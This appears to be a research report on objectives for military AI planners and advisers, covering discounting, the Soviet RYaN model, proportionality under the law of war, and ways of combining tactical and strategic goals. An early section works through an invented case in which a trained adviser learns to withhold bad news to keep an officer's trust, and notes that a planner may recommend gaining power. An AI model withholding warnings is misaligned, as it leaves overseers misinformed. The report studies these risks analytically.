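The obvious argument that a decision-support system avoids this danger is that it only ranks options on a screen, and a person decides. It commands no troops, and the officer can turn it off. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of agents that plan far ahead, proposes regulating AI agents by how long a sequence of actions they carry out on their own. By that test, a system that only advises would look fairly harmless.

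The defence is strongest for a planner that searches for moves inside a simulator. If the simulated battle contains no computer, operator or off switch, the planner can't plan to protect itself. But it can still recommend that the state gather power. The campaign model by McCarthy and colleagues assigns value to territory partly because holding it helps to gain more. A planner with a ten-year horizon might advise the state in the invented case to keep a garrison in the town and take over the port, since both would be useful whatever the state wanted later. Neighbouring states would see this as an occupation, whether or not the planner was also acting to preserve itself.

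The defence is weaker for a system that learns from what happens after people read its advice, because its future score depends on the officer's trust. Suppose it can point out a flaw in a plan the officer likes. Doing so would add 2 points to its score now, but the annoyed officer would follow its advice less often, which would lower the score by 0.1 points a month, starting the next month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.90, the later losses total 0.9 points, so reporting the flaw scores higher. With a factor of 0.99, they total 9.9 points, so staying silent scores higher. Training could therefore produce an adviser that withholds bad news, even if nobody intended it and the system never acts on its own.

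This example is invented, and no public evidence establishes that a military system has behaved this way. The evidence that people defer to such systems is better, and comes from the US Army War College's Pacific game and Central Command's use of Maven. If an officer would strike in 80 per cent of cases when the system recommends it and in 20 per cent when it doesn't, then 60 outcomes in every 100 depend on the system, so the objective behind its advice affects most of the results even though the officer makes each decision.

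Being able to reject a system's advice protects officers when they have the time and information to disagree. It protects them less when the system omits an option or a warning. Designers can remove the system's incentive to influence how much officers trust it by training it on people's immediate approval of each recommendation, but those people then have to consider the long-term consequences themselves.

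### The Soviet model of the balance of power

The Soviet Union's RYaN programme was an adviser with something like a strategic score. Run by the KGB, the Soviet security service, it was meant to give warning of a surprise American strike, and its name came from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest American account. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, got the review declassified and published it.

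According to the review, the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and filled it with tens of thousands of weighted items. About 200 employees entered new data on such things as the state budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, preferred 70 to leave a margin, and regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

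The analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They therefore used relative power as a proxy for the danger of war, but it was a poor proxy because relative power can decline when nobody's intentions have changed. If the score had followed economic growth alone, with the United States growing by 3 per cent a year and the Soviet Union by 1 per cent, it would have dropped from 45 to 40 in about six years of peace.

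The review states that the model was supposed to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a pre-emptive attack "might be justified". A partly blacked-out passage gives a timetable for attacking within a few weeks of that strength falling below 40. The Board found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet state, had made contingency plans based on the model's results. It was "not clear" how far the model influenced the Politburo. The Board suspected that a numerical model especially appealed to these leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

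The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that accounts of the period greatly exaggerate the programme's importance. Many focus on November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer and Soviet leaders supposedly feared a real attack. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. Officials were still arguing over its warning signs, which ranged from full car parks at government offices to large blood drives, and didn't settle the final list of 292 until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYaN a waste of time.

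Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and later the Soviet Union, also seems to have rejected the premise behind the score. In July 1981 he told the head of the East German security service that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted superiority in order to win without fighting.

Miles used archives from across the former Soviet bloc, while the Board relied mostly on American and British intelligence. His evidence is closer to the people who would have used RYaN, though the KGB's own archives remain largely closed. A CIA study (1997) judged that the Soviet fears were largely genuine. The computer may still have mattered little, since leaders who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 had reason to be afraid without it. RYaN is therefore weak evidence that software can push a government towards war. But if the Board's sources were right about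 the scale and its thresholds, a government did pay for a score in which long-term decline strengthened the case for attacking first.

American analysts had been too quick to dismiss the Soviet fears as propaganda. The Board also wanted them to give each explanation of Soviet behaviour two weights, one for the probability that it was correct and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. The same arithmetic is used to argue for preventive war, but here it supports a precaution. If an objective deducts 10 points for postponing an exercise and 1,000,000 for a nuclear war, postponing is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of war by more than 0.001 percentage points. Analysts couldn't verify that reduction either, but if they were wrong, NATO would lose only 10 points and could hold the exercise the following month.

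## Which consequences does the law of war count?

If an objective simply adds up consequences, a large enough benefit can offset any harm, including civilian deaths. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits such trades. The main rule, known as proportionality, is in Article 51(5)(b) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. It forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker can expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

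The rule concerns incidental harm, which is harm to civilians from an attack on a military target. Attacking civilians deliberately is unlawful whatever it would achieve. Commanders must decide on the information reasonably available at the time, so a later inquiry should not judge them with hindsight. No formula defines "excessive". Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, quotes an Israeli military manual that calls it "a question of degree". His report covers a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helped to organise, and does not state the ICRC's position.

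The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a rule of proportionality. According to an ICRC study, the rule also binds states as customary law, both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups such as the militia in the invented case. Jeffrey Lovitky, a former US Army lawyer, doubts that all its details apply to armed groups. In the Lieber Institute's *Application of the Principle of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* (2024), he points out that the companion treaty on conflicts with armed groups contains no proportionality test.

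### Which advantages count

The word "military" excludes much of what a strategist cares about. Lawyers generally agree that purely political, economic or psychological gains do not count, and one leading scholar says that even forcing the enemy to negotiate does not. The ICRC's 1987 commentary includes only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened. Harvard University's manual on air warfare is broader and includes any consequence that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's.

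According to the 1987 commentary, "concrete and direct" means that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close", and that attackers should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or that appear only in the long term. A British military manual likewise rules out a "pious hope" of later improvement. In one trial at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, prosecutors argued that a target's value also depends on the probability that the attack will destroy it, as it would in an expected score.

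Many states assess the advantage more broadly. Ten of them, including Britain, France and Germany, declared on ratifying the Protocol that they would consider the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its parts. The usual example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944. The raids achieved little where the bombs fell, but they helped convince Germany that the Allies would invade there instead of in Normandy.

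The dispute is over how much the "whole" can include. Lovitky quotes the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, under which "one may consider the entire war strategy" when assessing the advantage of attacking an object. Canada's manual refers to the military campaign, and an arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia referred to the whole armed conflict. But Gillard's *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments* reports agreement that an attack is neither a single strike nor an entire campaign. The American and Canadian manuals suggest that this agreement is weaker than she implies.

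The ICRC later softened its position. Its study of customary law, Lovitky notes, accepts an advantage felt "over a lengthy period of time" and away from the target. The limit on distant military gains is therefore less firm than the 1987 wording suggests, while the exclusion of purely political gains has stronger support.

Lovitky gives the example of an attack on one section of a 350-mile tunnel system. Suppose the system has 100 sections and each strike would kill five civilians. A planner that compares five deaths with the advantage of destroying the whole system may approve every strike. It would then have counted the same advantage 100 times, and 500 civilians would die. Comparing the advantage of the whole operation with its total harm avoids this error. Gillard considers that comparison a legal requirement. Lovitky recommends it to reduce the risk to civilians, though he admits that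 losses in a large operation are harder to estimate.

### Deaths after a power station is hit

The treaty does not require incidental harm to be "concrete and direct". Gillard concludes that such harm has to be foreseeable, and that distance in space or time alone does not exclude it. A longer delay makes harm harder to foresee because more can happen in between. Lawyers call the indirect results of an attack reverberating effects. For example, a child may step on an unexploded bomblet months after an attack, or a strike on a power station may stop the pumps that purify a city's water, and people may then die of disease.

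The best-known case is the coalition's bombing of Iraq's electricity system in 1991, which cut capacity to 15 per cent of its pre-war level. In the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, cites an estimate of about 70,000 civilian deaths. Hospitals lost capacity, vaccines could not be kept cold and sewage went untreated. Kolb thinks that commanders may not have been able to foresee these effects in 1991, but that armed forces have known about them since then. He would also consider how likely the harm is and whether what is destroyed can be repaired or replaced. When NATO bombed Serbian state television in 1999, for example, broadcasting resumed within hours.

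The US manual is narrower. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced the July 2023 edition, and Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* quotes the relevant section. That section generally limits expected harm to "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack" and adds that "remote harms" do not need to be considered. However, in one of the manual's examples, the loss of a power station would cut electricity to a hospital, and patients' deaths count if the attacker expects them to happen soon afterwards.

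Both sides therefore count the hospital patients. They disagree about foreseeable harm that comes later or through a longer chain of causes, such as a cholera outbreak two months after the water pumps fail. The ICRC says commanders should consider how the effects of a strike spread to endanger civilians' health. Denmark's 2020 manual includes harm that is foreseeable and causally linked to the attack. Under the American text, a planner could leave out the cholera as remote, depending largely on how long a period "soon" covers.

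Part of the apparent disagreement is about harms that nobody would count. The manual's examples of remote harm include jobs lost when an attack destroys a factory, but the Just Security essay points out that the rule would not cover lost jobs anyway, because they are not deaths, injuries or damage to objects. The essay proposes that the manual cover all "direct or indirect harms" that are reasonably foreseeable.

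This year's war with Iran made the question pressing again. Duke University's *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026) argues that power plants that support Iranian military operations can be lawful targets, but that any attack on them must also pass the proportionality test. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that assessments of strikes on oil installations in Tehran must include environmental damage and the harm that follows from it, as well as immediate casualties. Alex Grif, of the campaign group CIVIC, worries that states have become too willing to accept severe and foreseeable harm for speculative or marginal advantage. These are legal arguments by individuals, and no court has ruled on the strikes they discuss.

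### Foresight and doubt

Which harm is foreseeable depends partly on what an armed force can find out. In a longer report for Chatham House, a London research institute, Gillard (2018) notes that the information "reasonably available" varies with the attacker's resources and planning time. Better software could therefore widen the range of harm that commanders have to consider. An army whose system maps every cable between a substation and a city's water pumps can hardly claim that the loss of water was unforeseeable. Such physical effects should be easier to predict than effects on a town's politics, since engineers can trace the connections before the attack.

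US forces use the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology, a standard procedure, to help commanders estimate harm. The Just Security essay reports that the ICRC, some states and other commentators want commanders to model more than the weapon's immediate effects. A planner that took its harm estimates from a model of the blast alone would leave out the cholera even if its designers set a three-year horizon.

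Rare disasters are another difficulty, because an expected score includes them however unlikely they are, while the law, as Kolb reads it, can leave out very improbable harm. His example is an attack near a laboratory that holds dangerous viruses, where the commander has chosen a weapon and a way of detonating it that make a leak very unlikely. Kolb considers the leak too improbable to be "expected" harm, although a commander might still cancel the attack for policy reasons. He also thinks that a commander in real doubt may go ahead without assuming the worst. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's 1987 commentary, under which the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

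### One discount factor for both sides

Suppose a strike brings a military advantage worth 4 points now. The designers also hope it will lead to a political settlement worth 20 points in month 36. The score deducts 3 points for civilian deaths from the blast and 9 for civilian deaths from unsafe water in month 12, which the attacker can foresee. The last row of the table combines the 1987 commentary's view of advantages with the ICRC's broader view of harm.

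| Rule | Advantage counted | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly discount factor of 0.80 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Monthly discount factor of 0.90 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Monthly discount factor of 0.99 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| The ICRC's reading | 4 | 12 |

The strike comes out ahead at a discount factor of 0.80 because discounting has removed most of the deaths from unsafe water from the score, and at 0.99 because the settlement adds about 14 points. No single factor gives the totals in the last row, since any factor high enough to count the later deaths in full also counts the settlement. Those totals do not prove the strike unlawful, because the law sets no numerical ratio between advantage and harm. But a designer who wants the score to reflect this reading has to leave out the settlement and weight the later deaths by their probability, without also discounting them for delay.

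Gillard argues that advantages and harms must be assessed over the same timeframe. If an army counts it as an advantage that unexploded bomblets will keep enemy soldiers out of an area for months, it must also count the civilians the bomblets are likely to injure during those months. The kind of consequence matters more than its timing. A military gain six months after an attack may count if it is concrete enough, but a political settlement would not, even if it came the next day.

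The US manual could instead skew the comparison in favor of the attack. Suppose the 20 points in month 36 stood for the collapse of the militia as a fighting force. A planner might cite the "entire war strategy" to include them but dismiss the deaths in month 12 as remote, leaving 24 points of advantage against 3 of harm. The manual requires a good-faith expectation that the attack will contribute to its goal, but a collapse three years away may be too speculative to meet that test. Gillard's principle is a clearer safeguard, because anyone who claimed the gain in month 36 would also have to count foreseeable deaths up to that month.

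### The militia commander under the law

In the invented town, the militia commander is a military target, and a few weeks without bombings on the supply road is a military advantage near enough to count. Keeping the town on the government's side until the election is a political aim and can't justify deaths next door. The neighbours' deaths and the damage to their homes count as harm. So would deaths from unsafe water if the blast was likely to wreck the transformer that runs the town's pump. Civilian victims count whatever their nationality, including the attacking state's own civilians.

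Much of the political damage does not count as harm under the rule. The allied soldiers who would face an angry crowd are not civilians, and the collapse of the elders' talks is not a death, an injury or damage to an object. The rule does not mention displacement either, though Gillard suggests giving more weight to the destruction of inhabited homes than of deserted ones.

The town's anger may still matter because it reduces the military advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), Kevin Coble, a US Army lawyer, considers a drone strike on an enemy leader who has just picked up a hitchhiker. Coble thinks a commander could find that one civilian death is not excessive if the leader is important enough. But in a counter-insurgency the commander may also treat that death as a military loss, because such deaths help the insurgents.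 On this approach, an expected rise in attacks over the next six weeks would reduce the advantage of striking the house. It is less clear how to treat hostility in the third year. If attackers must disregard military gains that appear only in the long term, it seems consistent to disregard equally distant military losses too, and Gisel treats the place of such disadvantages as an open question.

Revenge attacks on civilians in the capital are also uncertain, because they would depend on a later decision by the militia. They would be easier to foresee if the officer had intelligence that the militia had already prepared them.

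Commanders must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, even when a strike would be proportionate. Coble's imaginary task force had planned to hit its target on a rural road for this reason. The militia commander will probably leave the house by morning, so a system that ranks only "strike tonight" and "keep watching" may omit the option the law favours, striking him on the road. The rule of proportionality can prohibit an attack but never requires one, so designers may prefer to build it in as a limit rather than as another term in the sum.

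### The law on going to war

A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. The United Nations Charter prohibits force against other states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. A state may also send troops at another government's invitation, as in the invented case. Longer-term aims matter more in this body of law. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of ending the attack, so lawyers look at the course of the whole war and may consider whether the attacks would otherwise resume. But most international lawyers reject self-defence against a threat that is not yet imminent. Their view would rule out most of the preventive wars that a system with a long-term objective might recommend, however large the future losses it counted.

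Lawyers use the word "proportionality" for both tests, and Gisel warns against mixing them. Under the Protocol's preamble, its protections apply in full whatever cause each side claims to be fighting for. A state defending itself therefore gets no larger allowance for civilian deaths than the state that attacked it. If designers scored every strike higher because the war was just, their planner would accept civilian deaths that are excessive under the law.

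## How can tactical and strategic goals be combined in one objective?

Designers can weight the tactical and strategic goals and add them into a single score. Decision theorists call a score that combines several measures a multi-attribute utility, where utility is a number for how much somebody values an outcome. Designers can also rank one goal strictly above the other, or set a fixed limit on civilian harm that the planner cannot exceed for tactical gain. They can also show the commander the options and leave the trade-off to the commander's judgment.

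Suppose the officer in the invented town has four options. The staff score each option from 0 to 10 on tactical success (ending the bombings) and on strategic success (keeping the town on the government's side).

| Option | Tactical score, T | Strategic score, S |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the house tonight | 10 | 0 |
| Strike the commander on the road tomorrow | 4 | 4 |
| Keep watching | 0 | 10 |
| Search the house tomorrow, when he has probably left | 1 | 3 |

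### Adding the goals together

A weighted sum gives each option the score

wT + (1 − w)S

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on tactical success. The method suits goods with market prices, because the prices serve as weights, but nobody sells a town's loyalty. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe what engineers usually do instead. They guess some numbers, run the system, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The guide objects that engineers then make a trade-off that belongs to the people responsible for the decision, and that they see only the few weightings they happen to try.

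A single total also makes decisions harder to explain. In one of the guide's examples, a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. A robot with one combined score can only reply that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. With separate scores, it could reply that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then dispute that estimate or the decision to put the dog's safety above the vase.

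In the invented town, the sum rules out a reasonable compromise. When w is 0.6, striking the house scores highest, with 6 points. When w is 0.4, watching scores highest, also with 6. At 0.5 they tie on 5. The strike on the road scores 4 at every weight, so it never comes first, even if the officer would prefer modest success on both measures to failure on one.

Tossing a coin to choose between striking the house and watching would average 5 on both measures and so beat the road on paper, but the town would get only one of the two outcomes. Hayes and colleagues accept such mixtures where results average out over many decisions, though they point out that patients would probably object if a doctor chose their medicines at random.

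Designers could multiply the scores instead, which gives the road 16 and both extremes 0. However, standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from each step, and the products from each step don't generally sum to the product of the total scores. If a force scores 10 and 0 in one month and 0 and 10 in the next, the product is 0 each month, but the two-month totals are 10 and 10, which multiply to 100.

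### Putting one goal first

Under a strict order of priority, which mathematicians call lexicographic because dictionaries sort words by their first letter before looking at the second, the planner chooses

the highest T among the options with the highest S.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this rule to any number of rewards and gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example. There is generally no straightforward way to write such an order as one reward, and giving S a very large weight only approximates it. If S counts 1,000 times as much as T, a tactical gain of 10 points still outweighs any strategic difference smaller than 0.01 points.

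If strategy comes first, the planner recommends watching. It would still recommend watching over an option that scored 10 for tactics and 9.99 for strategy, because the tactical score matters only when strategic scores tie. Strategic scores are rough estimates that rarely tie, so in practice the rule would ignore the tactical goal.

A common fix is to accept every option whose strategic score is above some threshold, then choose among those options by tactical score. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning systems handle priority orders badly. The usual method calculates a plan's value by adding the next reward to the value of what follows, but it does not apply to priority orders. Earlier programs therefore had no guarantee of finding the best plan, and some never reached the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose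 fixes, which they demonstrate on benchmark problems that do not resemble a military campaign.

### Setting a limit

With a hard constraint, the planner finds

the highest T among the options with S ≥ c

where c is the lowest acceptable strategic score. This form suits legal rules that no military gain can override. If c is 4, the planner recommends the strike on the road, and if c is 5, it recommends watching. Raising the limit by one point therefore costs 4 points of tactical success, although nobody has stated that price anywhere.

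The rule fails when no option meets the limit. Suppose the militia is about to bomb the market, which lowers the strategic score for watching to 3. With a c of 5, no option qualifies, and the planner produces no recommendation when the officer most needs one. Designers have to write a second rule for such emergencies, such as choosing the option closest to the limit, which here is the road.

### Showing the commander the options

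A planner can also leave the goals separate. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In symbols, a dominates b if

T(a) ≥ T(b) and S(a) ≥ S(b), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The planner discards every dominated option and shows the commander the rest. It discards searching the house because the strike on the road scores better on both measures. The other three options remain, including the strike on the road, which the weighted sum could never select.

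Hayes and colleagues call this the decision support scenario and recommend it when people's preferences are hard to specify in advance. If priorities change, the user can pick another plan from the same set without retraining the system. They suggest it for buying military equipment, where a government must guess what its forces will need in 15 years and revise the plan as politics and technology change. However, each switch costs money and may leave the forces temporarily unbalanced.

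Armies already ask their staffs for several courses of action. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) complains from his experience teaching the US Army's planning process that staffs get used to producing the plan their commander directed plus "two throwaways". A check for dominance would expose a throwaway that is worse than another plan on every measure, provided the staff scored it honestly.

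The method fails when there are too many measures, because one option then rarely beats another on all of them. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about 17 objectives for the purchase of a single tank. If scores on different measures are unrelated, about 5 out of 100 options remain on average with two measures. With 17, all 100 remain more than nine times out of ten, so the method usually doesn't narrow the commander's choice.

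### Restraint, combat and nothing in between

Even a short list is difficult if it consists of two extremes and a poor compromise. Smith and Dodd (2011), in *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives*, analyse how British field commanders respond to such choices. A commander's mission statement includes a tactical objective, such as securing a district, and describes how the commander's actions might affect public opinion, trust and the longer campaign. Smith and Dodd write the commander's utility as

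U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂

where U₁ measures tactical success, U₂ measures strategic success, and the weights k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. A rational commander, in their sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

In simulations, competent commanders mostly behaved this way. The exception was when no action did well on both objectives, but commanders could do fairly well by ignoring either one. Some were then liable to become hypervigilant, a state close to panic, or to suppress the decision. In the journal version, Smith and Dodd (2012) write that the apparent rationality of even experienced commanders "often evaporates" when the mission conflicts with the campaign. The preprint gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how often this happens, and a simulation may not reproduce the pressures of a real operation.

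Commanders who stay rational face another problem, because a tiny change in their weights can reverse the best action. Smith and Dodd describe each action by its intensity, d. More intensity improves the chance of tactical success and worsens the chance of strategic success. Let P₁(d) be the share of the possible tactical gain that the commander achieves at that intensity, and P₂(d) the share of the possible strategic damage that results. The best intensity is the one that maximises

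rP₁(d) − P₂(d)

The number r is the ratio of the weights, k₁/k₂, multiplied by the ratio of the tactical stakes to the strategic stakes. Smith and Dodd call the logarithm of r the commander's "daring".

Suppose that at every intensity the damage share is at least as large as the gain share. Complete restraint scores 0, and full combat, with all of the gain and all of the damage, scores r − 1. Anything in between scores at most (r − 1)P₁(d). If r is 0.99, this upper bound is never more than 0, so nothing beats restraint. If r is 1.01, the bound is never more than r − 1, so nothing beats full combat. A 2 per cent change in r therefore moves the best action from one extreme to the other. Smith and Dodd cite their earlier report for the formal proof.

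Two neighbouring commanders with almost identical values could therefore act in opposite ways, one attacking while the other withdraws. Two copies of a planner that maximises a weighted sum could also choose opposite actions if their weights differed slightly.

### The battle group's two units of time

In Smith and Dodd's worked example, a battle group in a city has the tactical task of securing two districts and the strategic task of evacuating vulnerable civilians from two others beforehand. Each task counts only if the group completes it in both of its districts. The mission can absorb 2 units of delay in total, and the commander must decide in advance how to divide them, with 1 + y units for securing and 1 − y for evacuating. The value of y ranges from −1, where all the delay is allotted to evacuating, to 1, where it is all allotted to securing.

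The commander is unsure how long the delays will be. A parameter called α describes how much the commander knows about them, and when α is 1 the value of a split is

r((1+y)/(1+y+λ))² + ((1−y)/(1−y+λ))²

The first squared fraction is the chance of securing both districts in the time allowed, and the second is the chance of evacuating both. λ (lambda) is the median delay in a district, although in one place the preprint treats a large λ as a short delay. The figures below were calculated from the paper's model for this report and do not appear in the paper.

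| With r = 1 | Even split | All spare time on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delays, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Longer delays, λ = 5 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

When λ is 1, an even split gives each task a 25 per cent chance, which is better in total than a 44 per cent chance at one task and none at the other. The advice is also fairly stable, since raising r to 1.2 moves the best y only to about 0.2 and still leaves about 0.8 units for the evacuation.

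At a λ of 5, splitting the spare time evenly leaves each task with less than a 3 per cent chance, while putting it all into one task gives that task about 8 per cent. The commander should therefore gamble on a single task, and even a small difference between r and 1 determines which. The model gives all the spare time to the tactical task when r is 1.01 and to the evacuation when r is 0.99.

For equal stakes, the extremes become better than the even split once λ exceeds about 1.41. Smith and Dodd conclude that senior officers should give commanders enough time to expect to finish both tasks. They also offer a more general test. If the intensity at which extra force adds most to tactical success is lower than the intensity at which it does most strategic damage, they expect commanders with similar values to choose similar compromises. The example passes this test when λ is 1, but the best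 y rises smoothly only until r reaches about 1.36, where it jumps from about 0.3 to 1.

Senior officers can also change how the two goals combine. If securing the districts is worthless unless the evacuation has succeeded, the utility becomes

U = k₁U₁U₂ + k₂U₂

The best plan is then always to finish the evacuation before turning to the tactical task. This removes the jump and makes commanders predictable. But a group whose evacuation has stalled would keep trying until time ran out, even if it could still have secured the other districts.

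Smith and Dodd point out that an enemy could exploit the original version. The enemy could make a confident commander uncertain, and push the decision towards the extremes, by putting all its effort early on into obstructing the evacuation of one district. The same tactic would work against a planner that recalculated as reports came in.

Software can at least show how close a recommendation is to reversing. *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* (2010), a University of Texas paper, proposes this kind of sensitivity analysis for the US Army's comparisons of plans. For the battle group, the commander would see on screen that the recommendation reverses between an r of 0.99 and 1.01, and would know that the model is no help in choosing between the two extremes.

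### Asking a commander for the weights

If the system ranks the options itself, somebody still has to supply the weights. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) divide a decision into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining their possible results, estimating the probability of each result, and deciding how much each result is worth. They would give machines most of the work on the first three steps and reserve the fourth for people.

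One method is to test proposed point values against imaginary choices. Suppose a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and deducts 500 for losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss then scores 1,000 points, the same as destroying two carriers and losing two fighters. If the commander strongly prefers one of these results, the values need adjusting.

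The officer in the town can answer similar questions. Suppose the officer is indifferent between a result that scores 10 for tactics and 2 for strategy and one that scores 0 for tactics and 8 for strategy. Then 10w + 2(1 − w) must equal 8(1 − w), so w is 0.375. At that weight, watching scores 6.25, the strike on the road 4 and the strike on the house 3.75. Watching has the highest score until w passes 0.5, so a modest error in the officer's answer would not change the advice.

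A further question can test whether a sum is the right form. With a w of 0.375, 5 points of tactical success are worth 3 points of strategic success anywhere on the scale. If an officer would accept that exchange when the town is friendly but refuse it when the town is about to change sides, fixed weights cannot describe the officer's preferences.

A simpler mistake is to weight the criteria improperly, which Schropfer, a US Army captain, writes in *Army Chemical Review* is a common error in the tables that staffs use to compare plans. Suppose a staff ranks two plans on two criteria, giving 1 to the better plan and 2 to the other, and the lowest total wins. Plan A is better on the important criterion and Plan B on the minor one, so both total 3. Doubling the ranks on the important criterion makes A win by 4 to 5, but B wins if the staff doubles the minor one by mistake. The ranks also don't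 show whether A is slightly or vastly better on the important criterion.

### Why weights may not transfer

DeWees and colleagues argue that commanders could set values in advance, and that subordinates and even autonomous machines could then act in the commander's absence. They think this would reflect a leader's values better than the most carefully written commander's intent. That is too optimistic, because people can apply the purpose stated in an intent to new circumstances, while a weight only records how the commander would trade one goal against another in the cases they were asked to imagine.

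The stakes can change while the weights stay the same. A commander who values a carrier at 1,000 points when the enemy has six may value the last one quite differently. The officer's w of 0.375 came from a town where a tactical score of 10 meant an end to the bombings. If the staff in the next town also give their best option a 10, although it would only stop one minor bomb-maker, the same w gives a much smaller gain the same value. In Smith and Dodd's terms, r should have fallen because less is at stake tactically, but the rescaled scores don't show this. Tying each score to a fixed description, such as the number of weeks without bombings, would avoid this error.

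People may also weigh the same choice differently depending on how they approach it. In *Choice Processes and Their Consequences*, 63 participants read two scenarios based on accounts from Canadian peacekeepers, each with a choice between a military ethic and a humanitarian one. Participants who reported deciding analytically tended to follow the military ethic, and those who reported relying on their feelings tended to follow the humanitarian one. How they reported deciding predicted their choice better than their ratings of the options did. These are correlations from self-reports, and people who already favoured the military ethic may describe themselves as analytical. But if the method of deciding does affect the choice, a calm exercise with point scores could produce weights that favour combat more than the officer's judgement would at the time. Inferring weights from past decisions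 would avoid the exercise, but the context of those decisions may have affected them too.

Fixed weights can fail even when neither the situation nor the commander changes. A designer might reasonably give tactical results a short time horizon and political results a long one, then add the two. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how this can fail, using the example of a person who chooses each day between work and play. The same numbers can describe a force that each month either launches strikes or supports the elders' talks. A month of strikes earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a month of support earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

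| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Strike every month | 1.00 |
| Support the talks every month | 3.00 |
| Strike for one month, then support the talks | 3.20 |
| Strike for two months, then support the talks | 3.18 |

The best plan is to strike for one month and then support the talks. The next month, the planner repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and strikes again. It postpones the talks forever, which is the worst plan in the table. This problem comes from adding together two goals with different discount factors, and a planner with one constant discount factor doesn't have it.

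Pitis proves that fixed weights cannot, in general, combine objectives that have different discount factors. The proof assumes that choices follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that today's plan for tomorrow matches what the planner will want tomorrow, and that two options get the same combined score whenever they score the same on every separate objective. These conditions can all hold only if the objectives share a discount factor.

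Pitis's remedy is to multiply each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step, so that the weights depend on what has already happened. If the two weights start equal, after one month the tactical goal has a weight of 0.5 and the strategic goal 0.9. Starting the talks at once now scores 2.70, and one more month of strikes before the talks scores 2.68, so the planner keeps to its plan. The program needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

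The drawback is that the original preferences determine all later decisions. After ten months the tactical weight would be about 0.3 per cent of the strategic weight, even if the militia had meanwhile surrounded the town. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of old weights fade, which lets later decision-makers' preferences count but makes decisions somewhat less consistent. Designers can avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for both goals, but then they have to choose a single horizon for both a strike and a political settlement.

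## How can the objective be taught to a learning system?

Once designers have decided how to combine the tactical and strategic goals, they still have to train a learning system to pursue the combined objective. Engineers can write the reward, translate a commander's stated intent into goals and limits, or infer the goal from what people choose. They can also make the system cautious about anything the written goal may have left out. Researchers have tried the first three methods in combat simulators, a board game and staged medical emergencies. The evidence for the fourth comes from much simpler test problems.

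### Writing the reward by hand

In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, a team from Airbus and the German armed forces, trained a program to command one side in a simulated battle. Each side has up to ten companies, and the attacker must take an area that the defender has to hold until the game ends.

The program receives the operator's objective as a short text, along with a map and tables of the forces on each side. Each objective has its own reward, and during training the simulator gives the reward that matches the text, so the program learns to connect the words with a way of fighting. Training starts with one fixed objective and some extra points for useful intermediate steps. Later the team draws several objectives at random and weights their rewards. The program gives its orders using only 22 words, digits and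 punctuation marks, because a larger vocabulary made training very slow.

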